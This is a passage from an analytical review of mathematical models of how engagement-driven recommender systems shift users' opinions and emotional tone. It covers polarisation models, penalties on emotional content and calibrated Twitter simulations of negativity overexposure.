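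The condition guarantees stability, but failing it doesn't always cause divergence. It fails once the engagement weight reaches about 1.73, but holding the user at an extreme becomes profitable only above about 2.38. Between those values, the user still returns to neutral, though more slowly as the weight rises. Above about 1.88, the feed shows content more extreme than the user.

Divergence does occur in some of Mariano and Frasca's examples. One of them, reduced to a single topic, has an engagement weight of 6, an effort weight of 1, and baseline and polarisation weights that add up to 9. The condition requires a sum above 9, so this example narrowly fails it. The cost is then (3x − u)², which the platform can reduce to zero by showing content three times as extreme as the user, because the engagement reward exactly cancels the large penalty on extremity. With an anchoring weight of 1,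 the user's distance from neutral doubles every 0.69 time units.

A later paper, *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026), includes a case where the condition fails and no best policy exists, yet nothing diverges. Policies that come closer to the lowest possible cost let the user return to neutral more slowly. No policy can reach that cost, because it would have to hold the user in place forever and also let them return.

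This later paper also adds a penalty on mismatch, the squared distance between the recommendation and the user's current opinion. With a mismatch weight of m, the condition for one user becomes

$$q + m > \frac{(e+2m)^2}{4(r+m)}$$

This penalty keeps recommendations close to the user, but it doesn't stop the user and the recommendations from becoming extreme together. Rearranging the inequality shows that the penalty can restore stability in a failing case only if q + r is greater than e. In the case with weights of 0.75, 2 and 1, the left side is 0.75 + m and the right side is 1 + m, so no mismatch weight is large enough.

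Opinions can't grow without limit on a scale from 0 to 1, so unlimited growth there would mean that users move as close to the end of the scale as their anchors allow. The results also require a recommender that plans ahead and knows the network and every user's opinion, so they describe a risk in designing such a system, not the behaviour of a typical feed today.

### Users who draw support from mixed evidence

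Users can become more extreme even when the content they see is balanced, because of how they respond to it. Dandekar and colleagues modelled biased assimilation, the tendency to readily accept evidence for one's own view and scrutinize opposing evidence. The idea comes from a 1979 experiment by the psychologist Charles Lord and colleagues, in which people with opposing views saw the same inconclusive evidence and both sides became more extreme.

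For one user in a fixed environment, the model first works out how much support the user sees for each end of the scale, F for 1 and G for 0:

$$F = s\,x(t)^b \qquad G = (1-s)\,(1-x(t))^b$$

The user's next opinion is then

$$x(t+1) = \frac{w\,x(t) + F}{w + F + G}$$

Here s is the average opinion the user encounters, w is the weight on their own opinion and b is their bias. If b is 0, the user takes a weighted average of their own opinion and s. A larger b gives more weight to whatever supports the side the user already favours.

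Suppose the environment is balanced at 0.5, w is 1 and the user starts at 0.6. Without bias, the user moves to 0.55 and eventually to 0.5. With a bias of 2, the same user moves to 0.62, then 0.64, and eventually to 1. Averaging could not have produced this result, because nobody started at 1 and no content was at 1.

When b is greater than 1, users who start above a threshold go to 1 and those who start below it go to 0. When b is 2, the threshold is 1 − s. If this rule applied to sentiment, an environment at s = 0.7 would send everyone who started above 0.3 to the top of the scale and everyone who started below 0.3 to complete calm. But the experiment concerned evidence on contested issues and doesn't show that people who are already irritated absorb anger in the same way.

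Dandekar and colleagues also studied two equal groups, one starting above 0.5 and the other equally far below it. People have more friends in their own group than in the other; the ratio between the two is the degree of homophily, h. The outcome depends on the bias:

- If b is at least 1, one group goes to 1 and the other to 0, even if homophily is weak.
- If b is below 1 but at least 2/(h + 1), the groups settle at different opinions short of the extremes.
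- If b is below 2/(h + 1), everyone ends at 0.5.

If people have three times as many friends in their own group as in the other, the boundary between agreement and lasting disagreement is a bias of 0.5. Having mostly similar friends can keep the groups apart, but it does not drive them further apart without biased assimilation.

The same paper compares three simple recommenders on a platform with equal numbers of red and blue books. Suppose 60% of a user's books are red, and the red shares of all users' collections are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The recommenders follow links from the user to the user's books, then to other owners of those books, and so on.

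| Recommender | Chance that it recommends a red book | Red share of accepted recommendations if the user is biased |
|---|---|---|
| Always shows the book most strongly linked to the user | 100% | 100% |
| Picks one of the user's books at random and shows the most similar book | 60% | 69% |
| Follows one random path through the links | 53% | 63% |

The biased user accepts 60% of red recommendations and 40% of blue ones, while an unbiased user accepts both colours equally often. The first recommender makes either user's collection redder, but the other two do so only if the user is biased. The first turns a slight preference into a single-colour feed because it always selects the top result. As in Rossi and colleagues' model, there are only two kinds of content, so books are either red or blue, with nothing in between.

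### Like-minded users who reinforce one another

Agreement itself can make people more extreme. Baumann, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling echo chambers and polarization dynamics in social networks*, let opinions take any positive or negative value. Users who meet someone on the same side become more convinced, while users on opposite sides move closer together. The rule is

$$\dot{x}_i = -x_i + K\sum_j A_{ij}(t)\tanh(\alpha x_j)$$

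The left side is the rate at which user i's opinion changes. K is the strength of social influence, A records who influences whom at a given moment, and α is how controversial the topic is. The function tanh keeps each person's influence between −1 and 1. On a controversial topic, even someone with a mild opinion exerts nearly full influence.

Unlike in averaging, influences add up, which is the important difference. Suppose the members of a group all hold the same opinion and their combined influence on each member is 3. If α is 1, a group that starts at 0.1 ends near 2.98, because every member keeps receiving support for the view they already hold. If α is 0.2, the same group falls to 0. The group moves away from 0 when the combined influence multiplied by α is greater than 1.

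Baumann and colleagues derived a similar threshold for a network in which contacts change quickly and users choose them at random:

$$\alpha_c \approx \frac{1}{(1+r)Km\langle a\rangle}$$

Here r is the chance that influence is mutual, m is the number of people an active user contacts, and ⟨a⟩ is users' average activity. With the settings used in the paper's main examples, the threshold is about 0.54.

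In the simulation, 1,000 users started with opinions spread evenly between −1 and 1. At a controversialness of 0.05, everyone became neutral. At 3, opinions moved far outside the starting range. If users chose contacts at random, the whole population ended up on one side. If they strongly preferred similar contacts, it split into two opposing camps. With a moderate preference, the split was temporary, and everyone eventually moved to one side.

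This model suits emotion better than Friedkin-Johnsen in one respect, because a user who meets nobody gradually returns to neutral. If the sentiment scale runs only from 0 for calm up through degrees of anger, with no negative values, reinforcement above the threshold could move the population only toward anger, even without a recommender or a stubborn extremist. A recommender would matter if it increased the number of contacts or the similarity between them.

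Baumann and colleagues compared the model with Twitter data on gun control, abortion and Obamacare. In both the model and the data, more active users tended to hold more extreme views, and users tended to be connected to people who agreed with them. But both patterns could also arise if people with extreme views post more and seek out similar accounts, so they don't establish that reinforcement made anyone extreme.

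### Tastes that grow with exposure

In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) studied a single user of a system that scores each item by multiplying a list of numbers for the user by a list of numbers for the item, the classic method of ranking a feed. A positive score means the predicted chance that the user will like the item is above 50%.

One assumption is that users' real reactions are always slightly stronger than the system predicts. For a user of medium sensitivity, an item with a predicted 62% chance of a like has a 79% chance, and an item with a predicted 38% chance has a 21% chance. The gap shrinks for items the user already likes very much, to half a percentage point at a prediction of 88%. The system learns from the reactions and raises its prediction, but the user's taste moves ahead of it again.

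Kalimeris and colleagues proved that the system's estimate of the user's tastes then grows stronger at every update, as long as the estimate doesn't start at exactly zero and the items vary in enough ways. In simulations, the chance of a like moved toward 1 for items with positive scores and toward 0 for the rest. The proof doesn't show how fast this happens.

The amplification follows almost directly from the assumption that users always go further than the recommender predicts, so the model's relevance depends on whether real users do. The model strengthens whatever taste the user already has, so someone with a slight preference for calm videos would develop a strong one. The danger is greatest for users who start with some interest in harmful content. In one simulation, such content made up only 1% of the items, but the recommender still increasingly concentrated on it, getting there through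 milder items that resembled it.

Facebook tested a remedy on users who had seen borderline nudity in more than a quarter of their videos in a week. It multiplied the ranking scores of such videos by 0.1 for 37,000 of these users and kept the usual feed for a control group of the same size. Over three weeks, likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2% in the treated group. The usual ranking had therefore shown these users more borderline nudity than was best even for engagement. The experiment did not measure whether earlier exposure had changed their preferences.

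### Users who move away from what they dislike

The last of the four assumptions, repulsion, is that users who see a view far from their own move further from it. Suppose two users start at 0.2 and 0.8, and at each step both move away from each other by a tenth of the distance between them. They go to 0.14 and 0.86, then to 0.07 and 0.93, and on the third step they reach the ends of the scale. Some models, including the one in *Exploring the foundation of social diversity and coherence* (2023), combine attraction between similar people with repulsion between dissimilar ones. Others add repulsion to biased assimilation, as Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2025) note in their review *Opinion dynamics: Statistical physics and beyond*.

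Repulsion occurs only when people who disagree come into contact. Baumann and colleagues cite earlier studies in which adding homophily to repulsion reduced polarisation, because people who dislike each other's views then meet less often. An engagement-ranked feed based on confirmation bias would have the same effect, whereas one that shows people posts they find enraging would increase contact between opponents and strengthen repulsion.

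Repulsion in opinion can occur together with attraction in sentiment. Someone who reads a furious post from a political opponent may become angrier and more committed to their own side, which moves them away from the opponent in opinion but closer in sentiment. Repulsion in sentiment would make calm users calmer when they saw angry posts, which would protect them. Evidence that people reject opposing views is therefore not evidence for or against the spread of anger.

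### Feeds that separate people without making them extreme

A feed can increase division without taking anyone outside the starting range. In *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion polarization*, Sîrbu, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018) started from a model in which two people who meet both adopt the midpoint of their opinions, but only if those opinions are within a set distance of each other. They then made people more likely to meet others with similar opinions, as a personalised feed might. At a bias strength of 1.6, someone whose opinion is 0.1 away is about nine times as likely to be chosen as someone whose opinion is 0.4 away.

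With 500 people and a tolerance of 0.32, random meetings led to agreement, while a bias of 1.6 usually left two groups of similar size. Bias also made agreement take far longer. At a tolerance of 0.4, the growth rate that Sîrbu and colleagues report implies that agreement takes about twenty times as long when the bias rises from 1 to 1.5. A real population might therefore never reach the agreement that the model eventually predicts.

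This is closer to fragmentation than to the polarisation in the title. Every meeting moves two people toward each other, so the most extreme opinion cannot become more extreme. The biased feed leaves people further apart than random meetings would, mainly because it prevents them from moving. For sentiment, such a feed would keep angry users angry for longer and away from calm ones.

The models therefore disagree less than their titles suggest, because they start from different assumptions and measure different kinds of drift.

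| Assumption | Result | Type of drift |
|---|---|---|
| Content exists only at the extremes | Users move toward the nearer end; a few intermediate positions can reverse this (Davidson and Ye) | Polarisation, beyond the starting range |
| Engagement is the product of user and item, on an opinion scale | The best item is always at the user's end of the scale | Polarisation, beyond the starting range |
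| The same product, on a sentiment scale from 0 to 1 | The best item is always at 1 | Higher average, beyond the starting range |
| A planning recommender gives the product too much weight (Mariano and Frasca) | Stability is no longer guaranteed, and opinions grow without limit in some cases | Beyond the starting range, in those cases |
| Extreme users engage more (D'Ignazi and colleagues) | Other users see and click more extreme news | More extreme and polarised reading; users' views are fixed |
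| Biased assimilation with a bias of at least 1 (Dandekar and colleagues) | Two opposing groups go to 0 and 1 | Polarisation, beyond the starting range |
| Like-minded users reinforce one another (Baumann and colleagues) | Above a threshold, everyone moves to one side or the population splits | Beyond the starting range; polarisation if homophily is strong |
| Users' reactions exceed predictions (Kalimeris and colleagues) | Existing likes and dislikes grow stronger | Beyond the user's own starting point |
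| Users move away from views they dislike | Opponents drive each other apart when they meet | Polarisation, beyond the starting range |
| Similar people meet more often, and only they influence each other (Sîrbu and colleagues) | More separate groups and much slower agreement | Fragmentation within the starting range |
| The feed favours viral content, and opinions are balanced around neutral (Davidson and Ye) | Users gather around one item, usually a neutral one | Less polarisation |

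## Theory: what happens in the models when the objective is changed

If ranking for engagement alone produces drift, a platform could also rank for something else. It could mix in random content, but this reduces clicks and takes no account of what the content is. Pagan and colleagues instead add a penalty on emotional items to the shared feed's engagement objective.

### A penalty on emotional items

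The recommender in their model minimises

$$\theta_M = \sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-u)^2 + \rho\, n\, u^2\, e^{-\delta a}$$

The first term is the usual engagement cost for n users. In the second, u is the item's emotional intensity, ρ is the strength of the penalty, a is the item's age and δ is the rate at which the penalty fades. The last factor is the novelty term, which penalises a new item in full and an older one less. If δ is 0, age makes no difference, and a myopic recommender shows

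$$u = \frac{\bar{x}}{1+\rho}$$

where x̄ is the users' average state. At ρ = 1, the feed is therefore half as intense as its audience.

The penalty has the same form as the engagement lost from a user at 0, so it works like adding ρn permanently calm users to the audience. In the six-user worked example, one such user lowered the five ordinary users' long-run state from 0.64 to 0.42. A penalty of ρ = 1 is equivalent to adding six such users, and it lowers the five ordinary users' long-run state to 0.18, below their starting state of 0.3.

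The table gives the long-run results for a myopic feed. Engagement is one minus the squared distance between a user and the item.

| ρ | Feed | Ordinary users | Their engagement | Extremist's engagement | Average engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 99.6% | 91% | 98% |
| 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 100% | 51% | 92% |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.18 | almost 100% | 29% | 88% |
| 2.5 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 99.9% | 14% | 86% |

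A penalty of about 0.39 cancels the extremist's effect, and a stronger one makes the ordinary users calmer than they were at the start. This probably explains why the distance between users' first and final states in Pagan and colleagues' own six-user network was smallest at a ρ of about 0.4 and grew on either side of it. That network has almost the same starting average.

The penalty needed to cancel the drift is much smaller in a larger audience. With 99 ordinary users instead of five, a ρ of about 0.02 is enough. At ρ = 1, the 99 users would fall to 0.08.

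Planning ahead also matters much less once there is a penalty. Without one, a planning recommender moves the five ordinary users to 0.84 and a myopic one moves them to 0.64. At ρ = 1, the figures are 0.17 and 0.18, because the simulated calm users now far outweigh the extremist. Pagan and colleagues likewise found almost no difference between the two recommenders in their penalised runs, and concluded that the myopic one is good enough to deploy.

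### Scoring real statements for emotion

Pagan and colleagues tested the penalty on 2,000 true and 2,000 false statements from LIAR2, a dataset drawn from news and social media and labelled by truthfulness. A language model, Mistral NeMo, rated each statement on six dimensions. Fear, disgust, anxiety and shock each count for 15% of the final score, and overall negativity and subjectivity for 20% each. Anger is not one of the six, but a furious statement would presumably score highly for negativity and subjectivity.

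The recommender has no access to the truth labels, so it can reduce falsehood only because false statements scored higher on average (0.537, against 0.379 for true ones). With 100 users, the engagement-only feed targets items scoring near 0.78, where false statements should be more common. At ρ = 2.5, the first item the recommender targets has a score near 0.22.

Compared with the engagement-only feed, the penalty cut the share of shown items that were false by about 76% with 100 users, at a ρ of around 2.5, and by up to about 70% with six users, at a ρ of around 1. With 100 users, the penalty also did better than random choice, which would produce a feed that was about half false. Even if every item in the engagement-only feed was false, a 76% cut would leave 24% false.

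The samples are small because only one item is selected per step, which gives 100 selections in a run with 100 users and 50 in a run with six users.

The false share rose slightly when ρ exceeded about 3. Pagan and colleagues attribute this to false statements in neutral language, which the penalty favours as much as neutral true ones. A made-up unemployment figure can score close to 0, while an accurate report of a massacre scores highly. If people who spread false claims learned to write calmly, the penalty would no longer demote their claims, but it would still demote the report of the massacre.

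The runs use a decay rate of 0, so they don't test the novelty penalty. The paper's convergence result requires a positive decay rate, which would exclude these runs, but this condition is stricter than necessary because the matrix in the proof is positive definite whenever ρ is above 0, even without decay. A positive rate would still change how the feed behaves. An angry post would get the full penalty when new and a smaller one at each later step, so the recommender might delay it instead of leaving it out.

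### What the penalty costs in engagement

Pagan and colleagues write in their abstract that median engagement "improves" in networks with extremist users, but in their results section they describe it as nearly constant across all values of ρ, while the average engagement cost rises. Both descriptions could fit what happens in the worked example. The engagement-only feed sits slightly above the ordinary users because it also has to suit the extremist, and a penalty moves it closer to the ordinary users. Their engagement rises only from 99.6% to almost 100%, which would look flat on a chart, and the extremist accounts for nearly all of the lost engagement.

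"Nearly constant" is therefore the safer summary, but only for the six-user network. With 100 users and no extremist, the mean and median engagement cost rose with ρ and levelled off at around 3. Pagan and colleagues call the increase modest and recommend a ρ between 1 and 2.5.

If the recommender can show any value, a ρ of 2.5 cuts average engagement at the first step from 98% to 67%, because users at 0.78 get an item at 0.22. The loss shrinks later only because the model's users take on the tone of what they see. If real users' moods did not follow the feed, the loss would persist, and the penalty would still reduce the number of false items but would not make users calmer.

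### Using the social network

A penalty can also apply to users' opinions instead of the items they see. The recommender of Chandrasekaran and colleagues maximises clicks minus a penalty on opinions below −0.5 or above 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1. Opinions between those limits are not penalised, so changing the opinion of someone who is already moderate does not itself reduce the penalty. The recommender also accounts for how a recommendation to one user affects that user's friends.

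In daily operation this recommender uses only clicks, but training it also requires users to report their opinions. In each of 500 trials, the platform shows every user content at a fixed random position for 100 steps, then asks them to rate their opinion. These trials are used to train neural networks to estimate opinions from clicks. Once the system is running, it also estimates how strongly each user's recommendations affect every other user. This takes 225 estimates for the 15 simulated users and would take a trillion for a million users.

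Compared with a version that ignored the network, the full design reduced the polarisation cost by about 9.3% and raised engagement by about 1.3%. Increasing the weight on polarisation didn't reduce engagement much, but this depends on why users click. Eight of the 15 users preferred extreme content on their own side, and the other seven preferred content close to their own opinion. If a user and their feed both move from 0.8 to 0.3, a user who prefers content close to their own opinion still clicks every time, while one who prefers extreme content clicks 55% of the time instead of 82%. Chandrasekaran and colleagues expect a larger loss of engagement if everyone prefers extreme content.

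The recommender in *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) uses the network more simply. It averages the opinions of everyone within d links of a user, counting only links through which influence reaches that user, and offers the content closest to that average. At d = 0, this is ordinary personalisation. The platform needs to know who influences whom and each user's current opinion, but not how stubborn each user is.

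The simulation had 600 users, each influenced by about 11 others, and 50 content creators who adapted to their audiences. Personalisation alone produced distinct clusters of users around creators. At a distance of three links (d = 3), clustering fell sharply while satisfaction, measured by how close content was to users' opinions, stayed high. At d = 6, clustering fell further, but satisfaction dropped considerably. Three links may be a good distance only in networks like this one, where most links join people with similar opinions. If more links joined people with different opinions, most of the population could be within three links of any user.

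Raising the average number of influencers from 11 to 21 also reduced clustering, even with purely personalised feeds. Users in this model divide a fixed amount of attention between friends and the feed, so stronger social ties leave the recommender with less influence.

This design is interesting for sentiment because it has no neutral target. The extremist in the six-user example would also have no effect on the five ordinary users, because none of them follows the extremist. But if one of them started to, and d were 2 or more, all five would get content at the average of the whole group, as they did with the shared feed, and would again end at 0.64 or higher. Increasing d breaks up clusters, but it also gives a hostile account more routes into other people's feeds.

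### Harm that users find elsewhere

An objective can include a penalty that has no effect. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, model a recommender that never shows harmful items. Users can still reject its suggestions and choose something elsewhere, and some of those choices are harmful. If p is the chance that a user accepts a recommendation, h is the harmful share of choices made elsewhere, and μ is the weight on harm, the recommender maximises

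$$p - \mu(1-p)h = (1+\mu h)\,p - \mu h$$

If users' tastes are fixed, so is h, and the only way to raise this total is to raise p. The best feed is then the one that maximises clicks, however large μ is.

The penalty matters once tastes respond to what people consume, because the feed can then change h. One natural method finds the best feed for users' current tastes, works out the tastes that this feed would produce, and repeats. Each round treats tastes as fixed and so ignores μ, and Chee and colleagues prove that the result can be arbitrarily far from the best feed. Their own method calculates how a change in the feed would change users' long-run tastes.

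They tested the new method on simulated users with tastes estimated from real film ratings, and counted a film as harmful if IMDb's parental guide rated it "Severe" in any category. For action films, 81% of its recommendations led to a click and 5.5% to a harmful choice, compared with 78% and 7.1% for a recommender that treated tastes as fixed. The new method got more clicks and led to fewer harmful choices than that recommender in all five genres. No other method got more clicks than the new one, except the repeated method for fantasy films (66.2% against 64.9%).

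There is no trade-off partly because of how harm is defined. For action films, the chance that a user chose something elsewhere fell from about 22% to 19%, and the harmful share of those choices fell from about 32% to 29%. The first drop was proportionally larger, so more than half of the improvement came from keeping users on the recommended films. That protects people only if the feed itself is harmless, which is disputed for angry content.

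The method also needs each user's original tastes, a description of every item, a list of the harmful ones, and a measure of how strongly harmful and harmless items change tastes. Pagan and colleagues' penalty needs only users' current states and a score for each item. It applies directly to the items the feed shows, so it doesn't require predicting how users will change.

### When a stronger push backfires

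A feed that is much calmer than its users may simply fail to reach them. The engagement cost records this as lost engagement, but in the Friedkin-Johnsen equation a distant item still pulls users harder than a close one. Grünter, Johansson and Fontan (2026), in *On personal recommendations in social networks*, assume that people discount distant recommendations:

$$x_i(t+1) = a\sum_j w_{ij}x_j(t) + (1-a)\,u_i\,e^{-\alpha(u_i-x_i(t))^2}$$

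Opinions run from −1 to 1, and the platform aims to move every user to 1. The first term in the model is the influence of other users, which has a total weight of a. The second is the recommendation, which has full weight if it matches the user's opinion and less weight the further it is from that opinion. A larger α makes this weight fall faster, which means that users accept a narrower range of content.

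Suppose α is 4 and the platform shows everyone the same item indefinitely. An item at 0.5 brings the whole population to 0.5. If the item is above about 0.78, the outcome depends on where people start. With an item at 0.9, a group that starts above about 0.55 goes to 0.9, but a group that starts at 0.3 falls to 0.05. That group ends up further from the target of 0.9 than it was at the start, and further than the item at 0.5 would have left it.

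The fall comes from how the equation treats rejection. When a user rejects an item, the second term shrinks to almost 0, which has the same effect as a recommendation to be neutral. If rejected items had no influence, the group would stay at 0.3. Because the backward movement depends on the formula, the safer conclusion is that a strong push may achieve nothing.

We can apply this to sentiment by setting calm at 1 and anger at −1. A very calm feed could fail with agitated users whom a feed only slightly calmer than they are would have reached. A fixed penalty doesn't adjust for this. In the 100-user network, with ρ at 2.5, the first item is 0.56 below the average user, on a scale only one unit long.

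Grünter and colleagues instead propose showing each user items a small distance from their current opinion, in the direction of the target. With α = 4, a user at 0 gets an item at 0.35, a user at 0.3 gets one at 0.53, and anyone above about 0.88 gets one at 1. They prove that this brings everyone to the target, and that no other sequence of items does so faster. The platform must know each user's current opinion and α, but doesn't need to know the network. If it knows only a range for α, using the highest value still guarantees that everyone reaches the target, though more slowly. Using too low a value can fail, because the items are then too far from the user. The objective contains no engagement term, so the model doesn't measure how many clicks a platform would lose.

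The proof also assumes that users have no stubbornness. People who keep returning to their starting view would probably stop short of the target.

### Who decides that calm is the right target?

A method that can lead people to calm by small steps could also lead them to fury. The penalty can also be aimed at either, because replacing u² with (u − τ)² makes the feed aim for any chosen level τ, and 0 has no special status mathematically. Pagan and colleagues choose 0 because false statements tend to be more emotional. They then recommend a range for ρ by weighing the share of false items against engagement, but neither measure accounts for what is lost when someone with good reason to be angry becomes calm.

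Suppose a town learns that its water is contaminated, and the news alone moves residents' sentiment to 0.6. With no extremist and no penalty, a feed that shows the average leaves it there. If residents have the same stubbornness and attention to the feed as the ordinary users in the worked example, a penalty of ρ = 1 reduces their sentiment to 0.16. It would remove the same share, about three quarters, whatever had caused the sentiment. People with a stubbornness of 0.5 would lose only 13%, so the penalty would mostly reduce the sentiment of people whose mood depends on what they see.

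A platform could reasonably reply that no ranking is neutral, and that an engagement-only feed already favours the mood of whoever is hardest to please. That is a good reason to correct the feed's effect, but not to move people below where they would have been without a feed.

Like Mariano and Frasca's stability model, *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* penalises distance from neutral separately from distance from the baseline, where users would settle without recommendations. A platform that used only the baseline penalty would leave the town's anger alone and still counteract an extremist's influence on the feed. Nobody can observe the baseline while the feed is running, so the platform would have to estimate it from a model of the network or from a group of users without the ranked feed. The most effective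 version of the design may also need everyone's opinions to choose each recommendation, although the paper develops other versions that use less information.

A cruder compromise is to set τ at a population's usual level. With τ = 0.3 and ρ = 1, the five ordinary users would end at 0.38, compared with 0.64 without a penalty and 0.18 with a target of 0. But the platform would still have to decide when the usual level had changed for a good reason.

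Users could also choose their own feeds. *Experiments offering social media users the choice to avoid toxic political content* (2026) tests how the mere offer of control affects users' experience by having respondents evaluate identical posts. Individual choice would let the town's residents keep their angry posts. It would do less to limit influence between users, because someone who chooses a calm feed still hears from friends who didn't.

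## Simulations fitted to platform data or run with language-model users

Researchers chose most of the numbers in the models described so far for plausibility or convenience. Other simulations are designed to resemble real platforms more closely, either by estimating users' behaviour from platform data or by having language models play the users.

### French political Twitter in a simulation

Chavalarias, Bouchaud and Panahi (2023), in *Can Few Lines of Code Change Society?*, simulated Twitter users whose habits they estimated from French political tweets. The tweets come from the Politoscope, a project that has collected them since 2016. The main estimates use autumn 2021, a few months before a presidential election, and the 110,000 most active users of that period. From these data they estimated:

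- **Opinions.** A map of who retweets whom arranges the French parties roughly in a circle. A user's opinion is a position on that circle, numbered from −1 to +1, with the two ends meeting.
- **Opinion change.** An automated search over many formulas settled on a linear rule. A user who retweets a message moves a fixed fraction of the way toward its author's opinion, and the fraction differs between users.
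- **Sharing.** The chance that a user retweets a message they have read falls roughly exponentially with the distance between reader and author.
- **Tone.** A language model classified 190,000 tweets by 500 users as negative or not. Each simulated user publishes a certain share of negative messages, drawn from the shares found among users with similar opinions.

The model averages opinions as the earlier models do, except that a message influences a user only if the user shares it. After 30 simulated days, more than 75% of the predicted opinions were within 0.05 of the real ones. This figure overstates how well the model predicts change, because users whose opinions hardly move are easy to predict. For more than 60% of the users whose opinions moved by more than 0.05, the error was less than a quarter of the movement.

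Each step of the simulation is one day. Users publish messages, scroll through a feed of messages from accounts they follow, stop to read some, and retweet some of those they read. Negativity bias makes a user more likely to stop at a negative message, by a factor that Chavalarias and colleagues also estimated from data. Whether the user then retweets it depends only on opinion.

Users also unfollow accounts they disagree with. For each account they follow, they keep a running disagreement score, δ, which changes daily:

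$$\delta(t+1) = \gamma\,\bigl(\delta(t) + n\,d\bigr)$$

Here n is the number of messages the user read from that account during the day, d is the distance between the two opinions, and γ reduces the weight of old disagreements. When δ passes a threshold, the user unfollows the account and follows a randomly chosen account two links away.

Chavalarias and colleagues set two parameters by hand, the fading rate and the threshold, because estimating them would require knowing what each user saw over a long period. In their runs on artificial networks, they set these to 0.9 and 0.5 respectively, which makes users rather intolerant. If opinions stay fixed, a user who reads one message a day from an account whose opinion differs from their own by 0.1 unfollows it after eight days, even though they would retweet its messages about 61% as often as those of an account with an identical opinion. Chavalarias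 and colleagues report that other values gave qualitatively the same results.

### Three engagement rankings and a chronological feed

The recommender is engagement-only and myopic. It uses a standard machine-learning method to predict how likely the user is to share each message and shows the most likely ones first. Nobody outside Twitter knew exactly what data its recommender used, so Chavalarias and colleagues built three versions with different inputs and compared them with a feed that shows the newest messages first. They measured overexposure, which is the share of negative messages in a user's feed divided by the share of negative messages among everything posted by the accounts the user follows. A ratio of 1 means the feed is as negative as what those accounts post.

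The table gives the results of one simulated month on the real network.

| Feed | What it uses | Average overexposure | Users above a ratio of 3.5 | Opinion groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Time of posting | None | 3.1% | – |
| Neg | Tone of the message, and how much negative content the user has shared | 26% | 2.6% | As separate as under the chronological feed |
| Pop | Popularity of message and author, and how often the user retweets the author | Above zero but below Neg | 2.6% | More separate |
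| PopNeg | Both sets of inputs | Above zero but below Neg | 3.6% | More separate |

If 40% of the messages from the accounts a user follows are negative, the average overexposure of 26% raises the negative share of the feed to about 50%. That change is noticeable, but the paper is best known for a much larger figure, an overexposure of up to 300% for some users. The abstract of the journal version, *Can a Single Line of Code Change Society?* (Chavalarias, Bouchaud and Panahi, 2024), gives the 300% figure but not the average.

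The 300% is weak evidence against engagement ranking, because the chronological feed has almost as many extreme cases as PopNeg and more than the other two. Chance can produce such cases even when a feed ignores tone. Suppose the accounts a user follows post 20 messages, one of them negative, and such a feed shows the user five. A quarter of the time, the five will include the negative message, making the feed 20% negative against 5% for the accounts, a ratio of 4.

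The ratio is also capped, because a feed can't be more than 100% negative. If 50% of the messages from the accounts a user follows are negative, the ratio can be at most 2. A ratio of 4 is possible only if at most 25% of those messages are negative. The largest ratios therefore belong to people who follow fairly calm accounts, and their feeds may still be less negative than the feed of an ordinary user who follows angrier ones.

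The average is the better evidence, since the chronological feed shows no overexposure on average and all three engagement rankings do. Pop ranks messages without using any information about tone, but it still raises negativity because users read and share negative messages more, which makes those messages and their authors popular. Removing tone from a recommender's inputs would therefore reduce the effect but not eliminate it.

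Overexposure appears in the model as soon as users have any negativity bias, and a stronger bias hardly increases it. The ranking depends only on which message scores higher, so if two messages differ only in tone, the negative one comes first whether it is 10% or 300% more likely to be read. In the earlier formula with a small bonus for intensity, by contrast, the feed's lead over the user was proportional to the bias. If ranking works as Chavalarias and colleagues model it, measuring a small negativity bias in people would not show that overexposure is small.

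### Who becomes influential

Twitter's own recommender had shaped the real network for years before the simulation began, so Chavalarias and colleagues also generated artificial networks of 25,000 users to see what each feed would do from the start. They gave the users traits drawn from the French data and ran each feed for two months. The networks split into more distinct communities under the engagement rankings than under the chronological feed. On the real network, the ranking had made no difference to this measure.

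Under engagement ranking, users who posted only negative messages were more than twice as common among the 1% of users with the most retweets per tweet as in the whole population. Users who posted negative messages half the time were about as common in both groups, and users who never posted negative messages were absent from the top 1%.

These always-negative users are the "toxic" users of the abstract. "Toxic" is a stronger word than the measurement supports, because a tone classifier can count even a polite tweet about a hospital closure as negative. Such users can also be "twice as common" in the top group without dominating it. If they were 5% of the population, they would be a little over 10% of the top group.

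They were significantly over-represented at the top even under the chronological feed, because users with a negativity bias read and retweet them more in any order. Engagement ranking adds to this advantage.

### More negative feeds, but no angrier users

Negativity in this model is a property of messages, unlike in the sentiment model of Pagan and colleagues. Users have opinions that can change, but they have no mood, and what they read doesn't affect the share of negative messages they post. In Friedkin-Johnsen terms, every user's tone has a stubbornness of 1. The model can therefore predict what people will see and whose messages will spread, but not whether anyone will become angrier.

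The recommender also differs in that it learns that users react more to negative messages and shows them more of these, rather than matching content to users' current states. Calm users can therefore get a feed more negative than the accounts they follow. This can happen without extremists, although people who always post negative messages supply much of what the recommender promotes.

The model can't show a drift to extreme opinions either, because it places opinions on a circle, which has no extremes. Its "polarisation" means that opinions become more uniform within communities and further apart between them. Pop and PopNeg produced this on the real network but Neg didn't, which suggests that it comes from the record of whom a user has retweeted before, the most informative input. Negative feeds and divided communities are separate effects in this model, with partly separate causes.

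### What the tweets could not settle

Calibration replaced several guesses with estimates. For example, many opinion models assume a sharp limit beyond which people ignore one another, but the French data showed a gradual decline. Calibration also allowed a partial check of the output. Among pairs of users with more than ten retweets a month, PopNeg reproduced the real distribution of retweets well, while Pop predicted too many heavy retweeters and the chronological feed too few. None of the simulated feeds predicted the rarer retweets well.

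But the data record what people shared, not what they saw, so Twitter's own ranking may have shaped them. Chavalarias and colleagues tried to remove this influence from the relation between opinion distance and sharing by comparing retweets with quotes, which people also use to disagree. They had no record of real feeds to check the 26% against. The abstract's claim that engagement ranking "necessarily" leads to overexposure holds within the model, given its assumption that people stop more often at negative messages. Audits of deployed feeds can test whether it also holds on actual platforms.

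### When unfollowing comes first

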